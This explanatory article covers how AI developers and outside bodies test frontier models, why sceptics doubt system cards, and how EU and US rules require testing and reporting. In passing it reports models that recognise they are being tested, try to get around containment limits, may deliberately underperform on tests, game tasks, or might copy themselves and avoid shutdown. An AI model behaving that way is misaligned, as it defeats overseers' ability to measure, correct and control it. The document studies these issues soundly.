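# Standardised AI evaluations and whether outside sceptics believe them

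## What are standard evaluation suites and system cards?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. An evaluation suite is a fixed set of evaluations that testers apply in the same way to every model so they can compare scores. Developers publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model and covers its tests, risks and safeguards. Some developers call this a model card.

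Evaluations help companies decide whether to release a model, hold it back or limit what the public can do with it. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described a cycle of testing and fixing before a company decides on a release.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Testing for a dangerous capability starts from a particular risk. One example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards. It distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological danger. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them with catastrophic effect. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can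 replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon.

Testers can't ethically ask a novice to build a weapon, so they choose tasks that represent part of the work. One example for CB-1 is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a multiple-choice test with images, developed by the nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. It resembles the "bottleneck assessment" described in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. In a bottleneck assessment, experts name a skill whose absence they think holds attackers back, and testers check whether the model has it.

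A harness is the software, tools and settings that surround a model during a test. Anthropic had recently updated the VCT harness to support the "thinking" and effort settings of newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 with the old harness and 0.55 with the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 with the old and 0.59 with the new. These differences are small, and Anthropic does not regard them as meaningful, but they swap the order of the two models.

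Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance. It matters here because a model with safeguards refuses many questions about pathogens, and a refusal lowers the score just as not knowing the answer would. Anthropic therefore used an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, with the safeguards removed, for several of its CB-1 scores. Even that version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks.

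Mythos 5.1 averaged 0.58 on VCT over repeated trials, more than two and a half times the human experts' average of 0.221. Anthropic counts a VCT result as "notable" once it reaches the experts' average, but that mark is not quite a threshold, which is a result at which a developer or a rule requires more safeguards or forbids release. The threshold that matters for release is CB-1, which concerns help towards a real weapon, and no formula determines from a VCT score whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic weighed the score together with its other evidence, including two long virology design tasks on which the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 against a mark of 0.80. It concluded that the model "may cross" CB-1 and treated it as having done so.

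Because the model crossed the threshold, its developer released it only with protections. These include classifiers that screen conversations in real time, controls on who may bypass the classifiers, payments to people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model.

The relevance of any of this to weapons depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Another CB-1 test in the same card shows how validity can fail. The model must design DNA fragments that assemble into dangerous viruses while evading gene-synthesis companies' screening, and Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic doubts that the result means much, because the automatic grader can reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would never produce a functioning virus. The company plans to drop the test.

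### Three claims about safety

A developer can defend a release on three different grounds, and evidence for one may be worth little for the others.

The inability argument is that a model is safe to release because it cannot do the dangerous thing. The relevant tests measure capability before safeguards are in place. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on types of evaluation describes them as a search for the upper bound of the model's capability, using every available tool, including further training. It also describes uplift studies, which are controlled trials where one group of people attempts steps of a task with the model and another with web search alone. The difference between the groups' results estimates how much the model adds. Poor elicitation undermines the inability argument, because a capable model looks harmless when testers don't try hard enough to draw out what it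 can do.

Once a model can do something dangerous, its developer has to argue that safeguards will stop people from using it that way. To check this, testers leave the safeguards on and attack them. Much of this work is red-teaming, in which people or programs act as adversaries and look for a "jailbreak", a prompt or technique that gets past the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released on 22 September 2026, reports that the company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards. This result is more reassuring if the attackers tried hard to find one.

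The claim that a model does not tend to misbehave is about what it does when nobody is trying to misuse it, such as whether it lies about finished work or exceeds its permissions. Testers place the model in invented situations and record what it does. Anthropic's main instrument is an automated behavioural audit across thousands of simulated scenarios, and its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that, in a separate test of containment, Opus 5.5 tried to get around its limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. This kind of evidence is particularly vulnerable to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement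 quoted by NPR that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching.

A model can do well on one of the three claims and poorly on another, so simply calling it "safe" can mislead readers. Opus 5.5 did best on the behavioural audit, but it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared when Anthropic tested it as a software agent without the commercial product's extra safeguards.

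### From model cards to system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed short documents stating what a trained model is for and how well it works under different conditions, particularly for different demographic groups. Mitchell and her colleagues worried that a good average score could hide poor performance for some of the people affected. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, covered more than this. It described dangerous uses of a general-purpose model, the experts OpenAI had recruited to look for them, and the measures the company had taken in response. The word "system" fits because the report covers filters and usage rules as well as the model.

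Use of the terms "system card" and "model card" has never been fully consistent. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a correction of "model card" to "system card" on 6 February, but an entry four days later refers to "the Opus 4.5 model card". The documents have also become much longer. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is over 200 pages long, with chapters on catastrophic risk, cyber capabilities, ordinary harmful requests, alignment and the model's welfare.

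### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5

The summary of the Opus 5.5 card gives the reasoning on biological and chemical weapons in only a few sentences. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities. Across the company's tests, it "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic argues that these weaknesses limit how far the model can substitute for scarce experts. It therefore does not treat Opus 5.5 as CB-2, and released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

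This combines two of the methods that the Frontier Model Forum describes. One is the bottleneck assessment, with rare expertise as the bottleneck. The other is a relative capability assessment, in which a developer shows that a new model performs much like an older one that it has already judged safe with certain safeguards, and then applies the same safeguards. Anthropic reasoned similarly two months earlier in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, where it compared that model with Fable 5. The method saves work when releases are frequent, but it means that the conclusion about Opus 5.5 can be no stronger than the evidence on Mythos 5.1.

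That evidence is mixed. Anthropic asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model as equal to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Reviewers found scaling errors of an order of magnitude and guessed figures for yields and doses. The model kept producing the same design however they prompted it. Users who knew the field tended to catch such mistakes, while others carried them forward, which is a fair reason to think the model does not yet replace an expert.

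A tabletop exercise fits the conclusion less well. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop fungus. Two of the biologists were plant pathologists and three were general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepts the organisers' reading that generalists with the model "largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario", though specialists kept a modest advantage. An exercise with five teams and a defensive problem cannot settle the matter, but overcoming an expertise gap is close to what CB-2 is about.

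"CB-2 not reached" is therefore a judgement over a body of evidence, and Anthropic's summary gives no score that would have reversed it. The commentator thezvi raised this objection to a later Anthropic card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He agreed that the model fell short of CB-2 but wanted to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold. The threshold has also changed, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated threshold for novel weapons among its policy changes. According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, the earlier wording covered significant help to threat actors in general, while the newer wording covers only replacing scarce world-class experts, which is strictly harder to reach. Anthropic may have good grounds for thinking that such experts are the real bottleneck, but an outsider comparing "not CB-2" across cards from different months would need to know that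 the wording had changed.

### A suite, a template and a mandate

People who call for "standardised" testing may want any of three things, the first of which is a fixed suite of tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists scores on categories of disallowed content beside those of earlier models, so readers can see whether the new model does worse. The scores still need interpreting. OpenAI investigated one low score on hate content and attributed it to translation requests that did not break its rules. Fixed suites also become less useful when models score so near a test's maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them (saturation), or when test questions or answers get into a model's training data (contamination). A suite that nobody could change would also have kept the DNA-screening test that Anthropic no longer trusts.

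A fixed template standardises the report but not the choice of tests. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, works roughly like this. NPR describes it as a set of minimum operating conditions, with a list of questions about the circumstances of an evaluation and conflicts of interest. Evaluators can answer the same questions whatever they tested, and readers can easily spot a missing answer.

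A mandate is an obligation to test or to publish. Legislators can impose one without prescribing the tests or the layout of the published report, and California and the European Union already place some duties on developers of the most capable models. A rule could also require a fixed suite of tests but let the company keep the results private. Mandates, standard tests and standard layouts have different effects on trust, so evidence that one works should not automatically be treated as evidence for the others.

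### Why outsiders have a problem of trust

A developer's launch depends partly on tests that the developer selects, runs and writes up itself. Anthropic says it ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. It also decides what the results mean. On a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second-tier threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sensible, but the company weighed them after it had seen the score, with a product waiting to launch. Developers would have less freedom to interpret results after the fact if they pre-registered each test, which means making a dated, tamper-evident record of its method, threshold and planned analysis before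 running it.

Third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or check its claims, provide some independence. The nonprofit METR (2026) examined Opus 5.5 before release to see how far it might speed up AI research. METR had access for 10 business days, took no payment and used five tasks. It drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. In its system card, Anthropic describes the external findings as consistent with its own conclusion on AI research. METR notes that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before it could publish. Under a newer arrangement, an embedded assessor works inside the company for a period with access to internal systems. Anthropic announced the first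 such arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture, in September 2026.

A sceptic can judge a test result by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if the model is safe than if it is unsafe. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of safe models and 80% of unsafe models would pass a suite. The ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.80, or about 1.2, so a reader who began at even odds should end about 54% confident that the model is safe. If only 5% of unsafe models would pass, the ratio is 19 and the same reader should end at 95%. The published pass looks identical in both cases because it doesn't show how often unsafe models would pass. That rate depends on the choice of tests, the harness and the elicitation, which outsiders know about mainly from the developer's own account.

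## Who doubts the results, and what would change their minds?

People doubt published evaluations for different reasons. Some think the tests make models look safer than they are. Others think developers advertise danger because it makes their products look powerful. A result that would convince one sceptic may therefore not convince another.

### Companies that grade themselves

Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, objects that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". She described this as standard practice in her keynote at an October 2024 workshop on third-party evaluation, according to a summary on Freedom to Tinker, a blog from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. She argued that it can bias the results and make them hard to generalise beyond one setting. A developer can bias results without cheating, by choosing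 the defensible tests and cut-offs that suit its model.

Chowdhury wants legal protection for independent evaluators and more people trained to do the work. At the same workshop, Lama Ahmad, who led red-teaming at OpenAI, said the company already recruited external red-teamers to look for new risks, gave specialist bodies such as government AI institutes particular areas to assess, and funded independent research on better evaluations. She also acknowledged that no clear framework existed for deciding which third-party evaluators to trust, and on which subjects.

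A stronger defence is that expertise and independence are hard to find in the same person. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British systems-assurance consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the necessary skill has probably crossed paths professionally with the companies. METR has disclosed ties of this kind. It works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with company employees. It also said that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Accenture, whose staff will work inside Anthropic as embedded assessors, has a separate business promoting Anthropic's tools to other companies. The press releases announcing the assessment did not address this.

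An industry-wide testing body would have a similar problem. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026 and said that industry would probably have to provide most of the money for its talent and computing, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. These replies explain why some conflict of interest is hard to avoid, but they give Chowdhury no reason to believe a particular result. Disclosure at least lets readers judge the size of the conflict.

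### How good the measurements are

Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, would doubt results even from a perfectly independent tester. She told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest forms of AI effectively. The score has more sources of variation when the test covers a system built around a model, and more still when several systems act together. "It's a mess," she said. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit concerned with people losing control of AI systems, said it is very difficult to make results informative outside the test setting.

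METR's "time horizon" is a good example because both its critics and one of its main authors have written about its weaknesses. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In a note that METR (2026) published, the author wrote that he still believes the core results but that many people overstate their precision. He added that people often misread a horizon of several hours as meaning that a model can work alone for that long, when models usually finish much faster than people do.

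Outside critics make stronger objections. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range frontier models moved through in 2025. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the software tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of people. If a model's result depends on 14 tasks, swapping a few of them could reverse the ranking of two models with similar ability. Such a small sample can still show that models have improved a great deal over several years, because the improvement is much larger than the error.

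Mallen himself gave the best defence of immature measurements, saying there is now "pretty strong evidence" that when current systems game a task, they are not doing so for some long-term goal beyond it. This claim is limited, many observations can support it, and it matters for safety. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the research nonprofit Transluce, told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about its models, but that it is hard to say at any given time whether they are sufficient. Reuel could agree with both Mallen and Stosz and still want the results to include error bars.

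### Whether any present test could show safety

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long worried about catastrophic risk from AI, make a more fundamental objection. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), they examine the inability argument, in which evaluators infer that a model lacks a dangerous capability because it fails tasks that stand in for the real danger. That inference depends on three assumptions, which Barnett and Thiergart think developers should have to state and defend.

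The first assumption is that the evaluators thought of every relevant route to harm. The second is that the stand-in tasks are necessary steps, so a model that fails them must also fail at the real task. Suppose evaluators test whether a model can write code that breaks into a company's network. A model that fails could still persuade an employee to hand over a password, which the test would have missed. The third is that elicitation was adequate.

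Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people. Domain experts can study what attackers know, and testers can use versions of the model without safety training while the public gets only monitored access. Barnett and Thiergart are much more pessimistic about a model that acts on its own. It might find a route to harm that no human considered, or deliberately do badly on the test. They see no current way to show that evaluators have reached the limit of its abilities.

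Predicting the next model's abilities is harder still. Developers look for "precursor" abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, and they plan to stop or add protections when they find them. This works only if the precursor appears far enough ahead of the dangerous ability in training for somebody to notice. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can predict the size of that gap, or even whether there will be one. A good forecasting record might provide some confidence, but there may be too few generations of models before a dangerous one to build such a record.

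They propose that developers publish their assumptions and reasons for outside experts to review, and that development stop if the reasons are inadequate. A higher score on the same tests would therefore do little to change their minds. They still think companies should run evaluations, because the results can be informative even when the assumptions are unproven, but they object to using those results as proof of safety.

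Defenders of evaluations can point out that this criticism applies mainly when a model fails a dangerous task. If the model succeeds, it has shown the ability, even if elicitation was imperfect. An evaluation can therefore be good evidence that a model is dangerous but poor evidence that it is safe. Developers also rely less than they once did on arguing that their models lack dangerous abilities, and Anthropic now defends models that may cross CB-1 by pointing to their safeguards. That argument still requires somebody to have thought of the right attacks, so it still depends on the first of Barnett and Thiergart's assumptions.

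The remaining disagreement is largely about who must prove what. Stosz argues that evaluations are among the best evidence available, which is a reason to use them. Barnett and Thiergart would stop development if the best available evidence is not good enough, and defenders who want development to continue have to explain why the risk of being wrong is acceptable.

### Claims of danger as advertising

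Other sceptics think developers overstate what their models can do. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends reading model releases and their documentation as advertising for customers and investors, though it does not conclude that everything in them is false. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called public warnings about AI "irresponsible" in September 2026, as CNA reported, but he did not dispute any test result. He also has a commercial interest, since Nvidia's chips power most of the systems concerned.

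This suspicion and Chowdhury's can both be right about the same company, although they seem to contradict each other. A developer with a product to sell gains by making its model look capable and its safeguards look strong, so it may overstate both.

In the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, a speaker for the forum, which is the developers' own association, conceded that today's cyber capabilities follow a long-standing trend and are not an unexpected jump. But the speaker also said they pose credible risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Gradual progress doesn't show that the risk is exaggerated, because a new model can be only a little better than the last one and still be dangerous, particularly if the last one was nearly good enough to do harm.

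### Safety depends on use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay called *AI safety is not a model property* that testers are wrong to look for safety in the model itself. The same persuasive email can be used for marketing or for fraud, and a model asked to write it cannot tell which the user intends. They concluded that defences against misuse should sit mainly outside the model, for example in the systems that scan incoming email.

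The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in *Under the radar?* (2024) that evaluations alone cannot establish how safe models and the products built on them are for people in real conditions. A model might answer medical questions well in a test and still hurt patients if a clinic uses it without a doctor checking the answers. The institute is concerned about ordinary harms like this as well as catastrophes.

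There are two good replies to this objection. First, some dangers come from the model itself. If it can break into a poorly defended network, anybody who gets past its safeguards can use that ability, whatever the developer intended. Second, some evaluations already cover more than the model. Uplift studies include the user, and tests of safeguards cover the whole product. Narayanan and Kapoor also saw a use for red-teaming as early warning of what attackers may soon be able to do. Their objection is much stronger against a report's overall verdict of "safe" than against its individual measurements.

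### Why more tests may not persuade a distrustful reader

Simple arithmetic shows how Chowdhury's doubt differs from the others. A reader starts with some odds that a model is safe and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose safe models pass a test 95% of the time and unsafe ones 10%, so a safe model is 9.5 times as likely to pass. If a reader starts out 50% confident that a model is safe, a pass raises that confidence to about 90%.

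A more sceptical reader might see a 50% chance that the process produces a pass whether or not the model is safe, because the company might drop tests that go badly or keep adjusting the harness until the result is acceptable. For this reader, the probability that a safe model passes is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.95), or 0.975, and the probability that an unsafe model passes is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.10), or 0.55. The ratio between them falls to about 1.8, so the same pass raises the reader's belief that the model is safe to only about 64%.

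Running more tests barely helps if every test shares the flaw. Unsafe models would still pass everything at least half the time, so the ratio can't exceed 1/0.5 = 2. Even an otherwise flawless set of tests would leave this reader at 67%. In general, if the reader puts the chance of a guaranteed pass at *q*, the ratio can't exceed 1/*q*.

| Chance that the process passes every model | Tests, all passed | Likelihood ratio | Belief in safety, starting from 50% |
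|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 9.5 | 90% |
| 50% | 1 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 50% | 2 | 1.9 | 65% |
| 50% | 10 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 10% | 1 | 5.0 | 83% |

The row for ten tests is slightly worse than the row for one because even a safe model sometimes fails an honest test, and would pass ten in a row only about 60% of the time. A perfect record therefore raises the reader's suspicion that the process is rigged from 50% to about 77%. Lowering the initial suspicion to 10% and running one test helps far more than adding nine tests.

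A distrustful reader has no reason to discount a failure, because a process that always produces a pass can't produce one. With these numbers, a failure is 18 times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one, for both readers. This may be why an unfavourable result in a company's own report can be more convincing than a page of good ones. Sceptics who think companies exaggerate danger discount alarming results rather than reassuring ones.

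The model is crude because it treats safety as a yes-or-no matter and assumes the tests are otherwise independent. It also doesn't capture every doubt. Reuel worries that nobody knows the 95% and 10% figures well, while Barnett and Thiergart would say that the 10% has no justified upper limit. Better tests would help with both problems but do little about distrust of the process. Addressing that distrust requires evidence about how the company chose and reported its results, such as a record made in advance or an outsider who saw all of them.

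### Findings that forecasters said would move them

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked sceptics what would change their minds about AI risk. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of prediction. The other eleven were worried about AI and were recruited largely on recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The sceptics doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe, which is different from doubting a developer's claim that a model is safe.

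Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. The median sceptic began at 0.1% and the median concerned participant at 25%. They read, argued on a forum and held moderated calls in which they had to summarise each other's views, which they could generally do well. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the work and the concerned group 31. By the end, the median estimates were 0.12% and 20%. Several of those who changed their estimate credited outside events, including policymakers' reactions to GPT-4, rather than the discussions.

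The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates. The crux expected to reduce disagreement most was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude that leading models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown "in the wild". Counting a short and a long version of the question together, it was the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

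The median sceptic said that a positive finding would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but gave such a finding only a 1% chance. The concerned group's median chance for a positive finding was 25%, and without one their median estimate would fall from 25% to about 23%. Most of the expected agreement would therefore come from the concerned group lowering their estimates after years in which evaluators found nothing.

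Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of one pair, aliased Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.20% and Yael put it at 22.9%. After a positive finding, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so they would be further apart. After a negative finding, they would be at about 0.196% and 19.4%. By the study's measure, which weights the two outcomes by how likely the pair thinks each is, their disagreement would be expected to narrow by about 5%.

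One sceptic, James, said that even a positive finding might not mean disaster, because the abilities might exist only in a weak form and the discovery could lead people to improve their guardrails. Some concerned participants also said a positive result could reassure them, since it would show that evaluators were doing their job well enough to catch the problem. The same result can therefore count for or against safety, depending on what the reader expects to happen next.

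A testing mandate changed the forecasts much less than a test result did. Participants considered whether the United States would, by 2030, require AI systems to be tested before deployment. The concerned group's median probability was 80% and the sceptics' was 10%, but neither group's median estimate of the risk of catastrophe changed with the answer. Participants spent at most ten minutes on these forecasts, and the question gave no detail on how good the rule would be. Even so, the forecasts are a reason not to assume that compulsory testing will reassure anybody by itself.

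The source of a finding also mattered. Each group's most informative question for the period to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If several named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, the concerned group would change its own estimate a great deal, but the median sceptic would not change theirs at all. An assurance from experts whom only one side trusts could therefore widen the disagreement.

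These are people's predictions about their own future beliefs, and they may be wrong. The numbers also depended on how much time people had. The concerned group's median probability of the METR finding was 40% in the ten-minute version and 25% in the one-hour version, although the wording differed slightly. The study had 22 participants, selected for their disagreement, so it is better at showing which kinds of evidence matter to whom than at measuring how much they matter to the public.

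In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 ordinary users and surveyed a census-matched sample of 302 more about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The labels increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, in both low-stakes and high-stakes situations. Interviewees thought a label could ease concerns about privacy and data protection, but it was less help with concerns about how well the system performed. A label can reassure people whether or not the audit behind it was any good, so Chowdhury or Reuel would want to see the audit itself.

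### Claude Mythos Preview

The arguments over Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 show what happens when an outside body checks a developer's claim. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) reported that its system card ran to 244 pages, and that the company had decided against general release because the model was so good at finding unknown security flaws. Only selected companies, including Microsoft and Apple, would get it at first.

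Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about large language models, replied a day later in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He said that Anthropic had given the model an easier job than real attackers face, because it had turned off "sandboxing", which isolates a program so that a flaw in it does less damage. He also said that openly available models could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, reached a similar view from Anthropic's own figures. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, he noted that the model scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, against 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, and called the gain solid incremental progress.

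The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) then published its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In "capture-the-flag" challenges, a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, called "The Last Ones", which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

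AISI's analysis was better evidence than Anthropic's announcement for anyone who suspected advertising, because AISI had no product to sell. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that this independent analysis backed up Anthropic's claims about the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities.

AISI's evaluation also supported part of Marcus's objection. AISI had directed Mythos Preview to attack and given it network access. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had access to the network, but that the tests could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a second simulation, of an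 industrial control system. It got stuck on the ordinary computing parts, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

Many people online were alarmed when METR published a new time-horizon graph that put Mythos Preview at about sixteen hours. Marcus responded in May with *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, pointing out that the graph requires only 50% success and covers only software tasks. He wanted to see results at 95% or 99%, because unreliability has been the main problem with generative AI. He also suspected that much of the recent progress came from tools around the models, such as code interpreters, rather than from larger models. He wrote that Mythos was "awfully good at coding relative to its predecessors", but that this was no evidence of an important step towards broad superintelligence.

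Marcus's point about reliability is a good one for anybody thinking of replacing an employee with a model, but it is weaker for cyberattacks, where an attacker can often try again. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts give about an 83% chance that at least one works. This calculation holds only if a failed attempt does not alert the victim, which AISI's simulations could not test because they had no defenders. METR's graph and AISI's simulations also measure different things. Somebody can agree with Marcus that Mythos Preview is far from general intelligence and still think Anthropic was right to restrict it.

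A few days after Marcus's post, AISI published further results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In November 2025, the institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well above both trends, though AISI did not know whether they marked the start of a faster one. These results go against the description of Mythos as merely incremental, at least on AISI's narrow set of cyber tasks.

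In the new simulation attempts reported in May, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish the rise on The Last Ones from luck, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. AISI repeated that its evidence did not show how the models would do against defended company systems. It plans to build simulations with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Scores on those would bear directly on Marcus's complaint that the model had an easier job than real attackers do.

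## What do laws and industry bodies require developers to test and report?

Rules on AI testing differ mostly in how much they let the developer decide. A rule can specify the tests, the form of the report, or the process of testing and checking, or it can only require the developer to publish something. The European and American rules for the largest developers mostly specify the process or require publication, and let each company choose its tests. China's standard for generative AI comes closest to a fixed, compulsory set of tests, though companies still write their own questions.

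### The EU's Model Report

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office before they put a new model on the market. The report describes the model, explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, and sets out the evaluations and safeguards behind that judgement.

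The code therefore sets the report's headings and some of its subjects. Every signatory must consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must use rigorous, up-to-date methods, but the code does not name the tests, so two companies could fill in the same headings with results that nobody can compare.

Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators unless the new model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. The first exception resembles the way Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. Both exceptions are reasonable because there are few qualified evaluators and companies release models often, but a company that regularly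 relied on these exceptions would seldom face an outside test.

The AI Office receives companies' full Model Reports, but companies have to publish summaries only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Outside sceptics therefore mostly have to trust that the Office's staff read the full reports carefully.

### State laws that rely on publication

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires more public disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds and how they assess and respond to catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic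 risk.

SB 53 does not say which evaluations a company must run or what score is too dangerous, so a developer can comply by following a weak framework. The law can still discourage weak frameworks, because critics can read them and compare them with other companies'. This works only if the published reports are informative.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments after its passage brought it close to California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, groups both laws with Illinois's statute, SB 315, as closely related laws on frontier safety.

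Two other California bills concern those who certify or audit AI developers. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and certification would have given a developer a defence against some lawsuits over harm. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to prefer a lenient certifier. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a public register where AI auditors would enrol and people could report their misconduct. The register would help readers find out who an auditor is, but it would not improve the auditor's tests.

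### The FRONTIER Act and licensed verifiers

The federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would combine publication with two kinds of outside checking. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, which was introduced and referred to committee on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that its lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress might combine it with other AI bills for a vote in December.

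The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a very large developer, those thresholds rise to $5 billion and $10 billion. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

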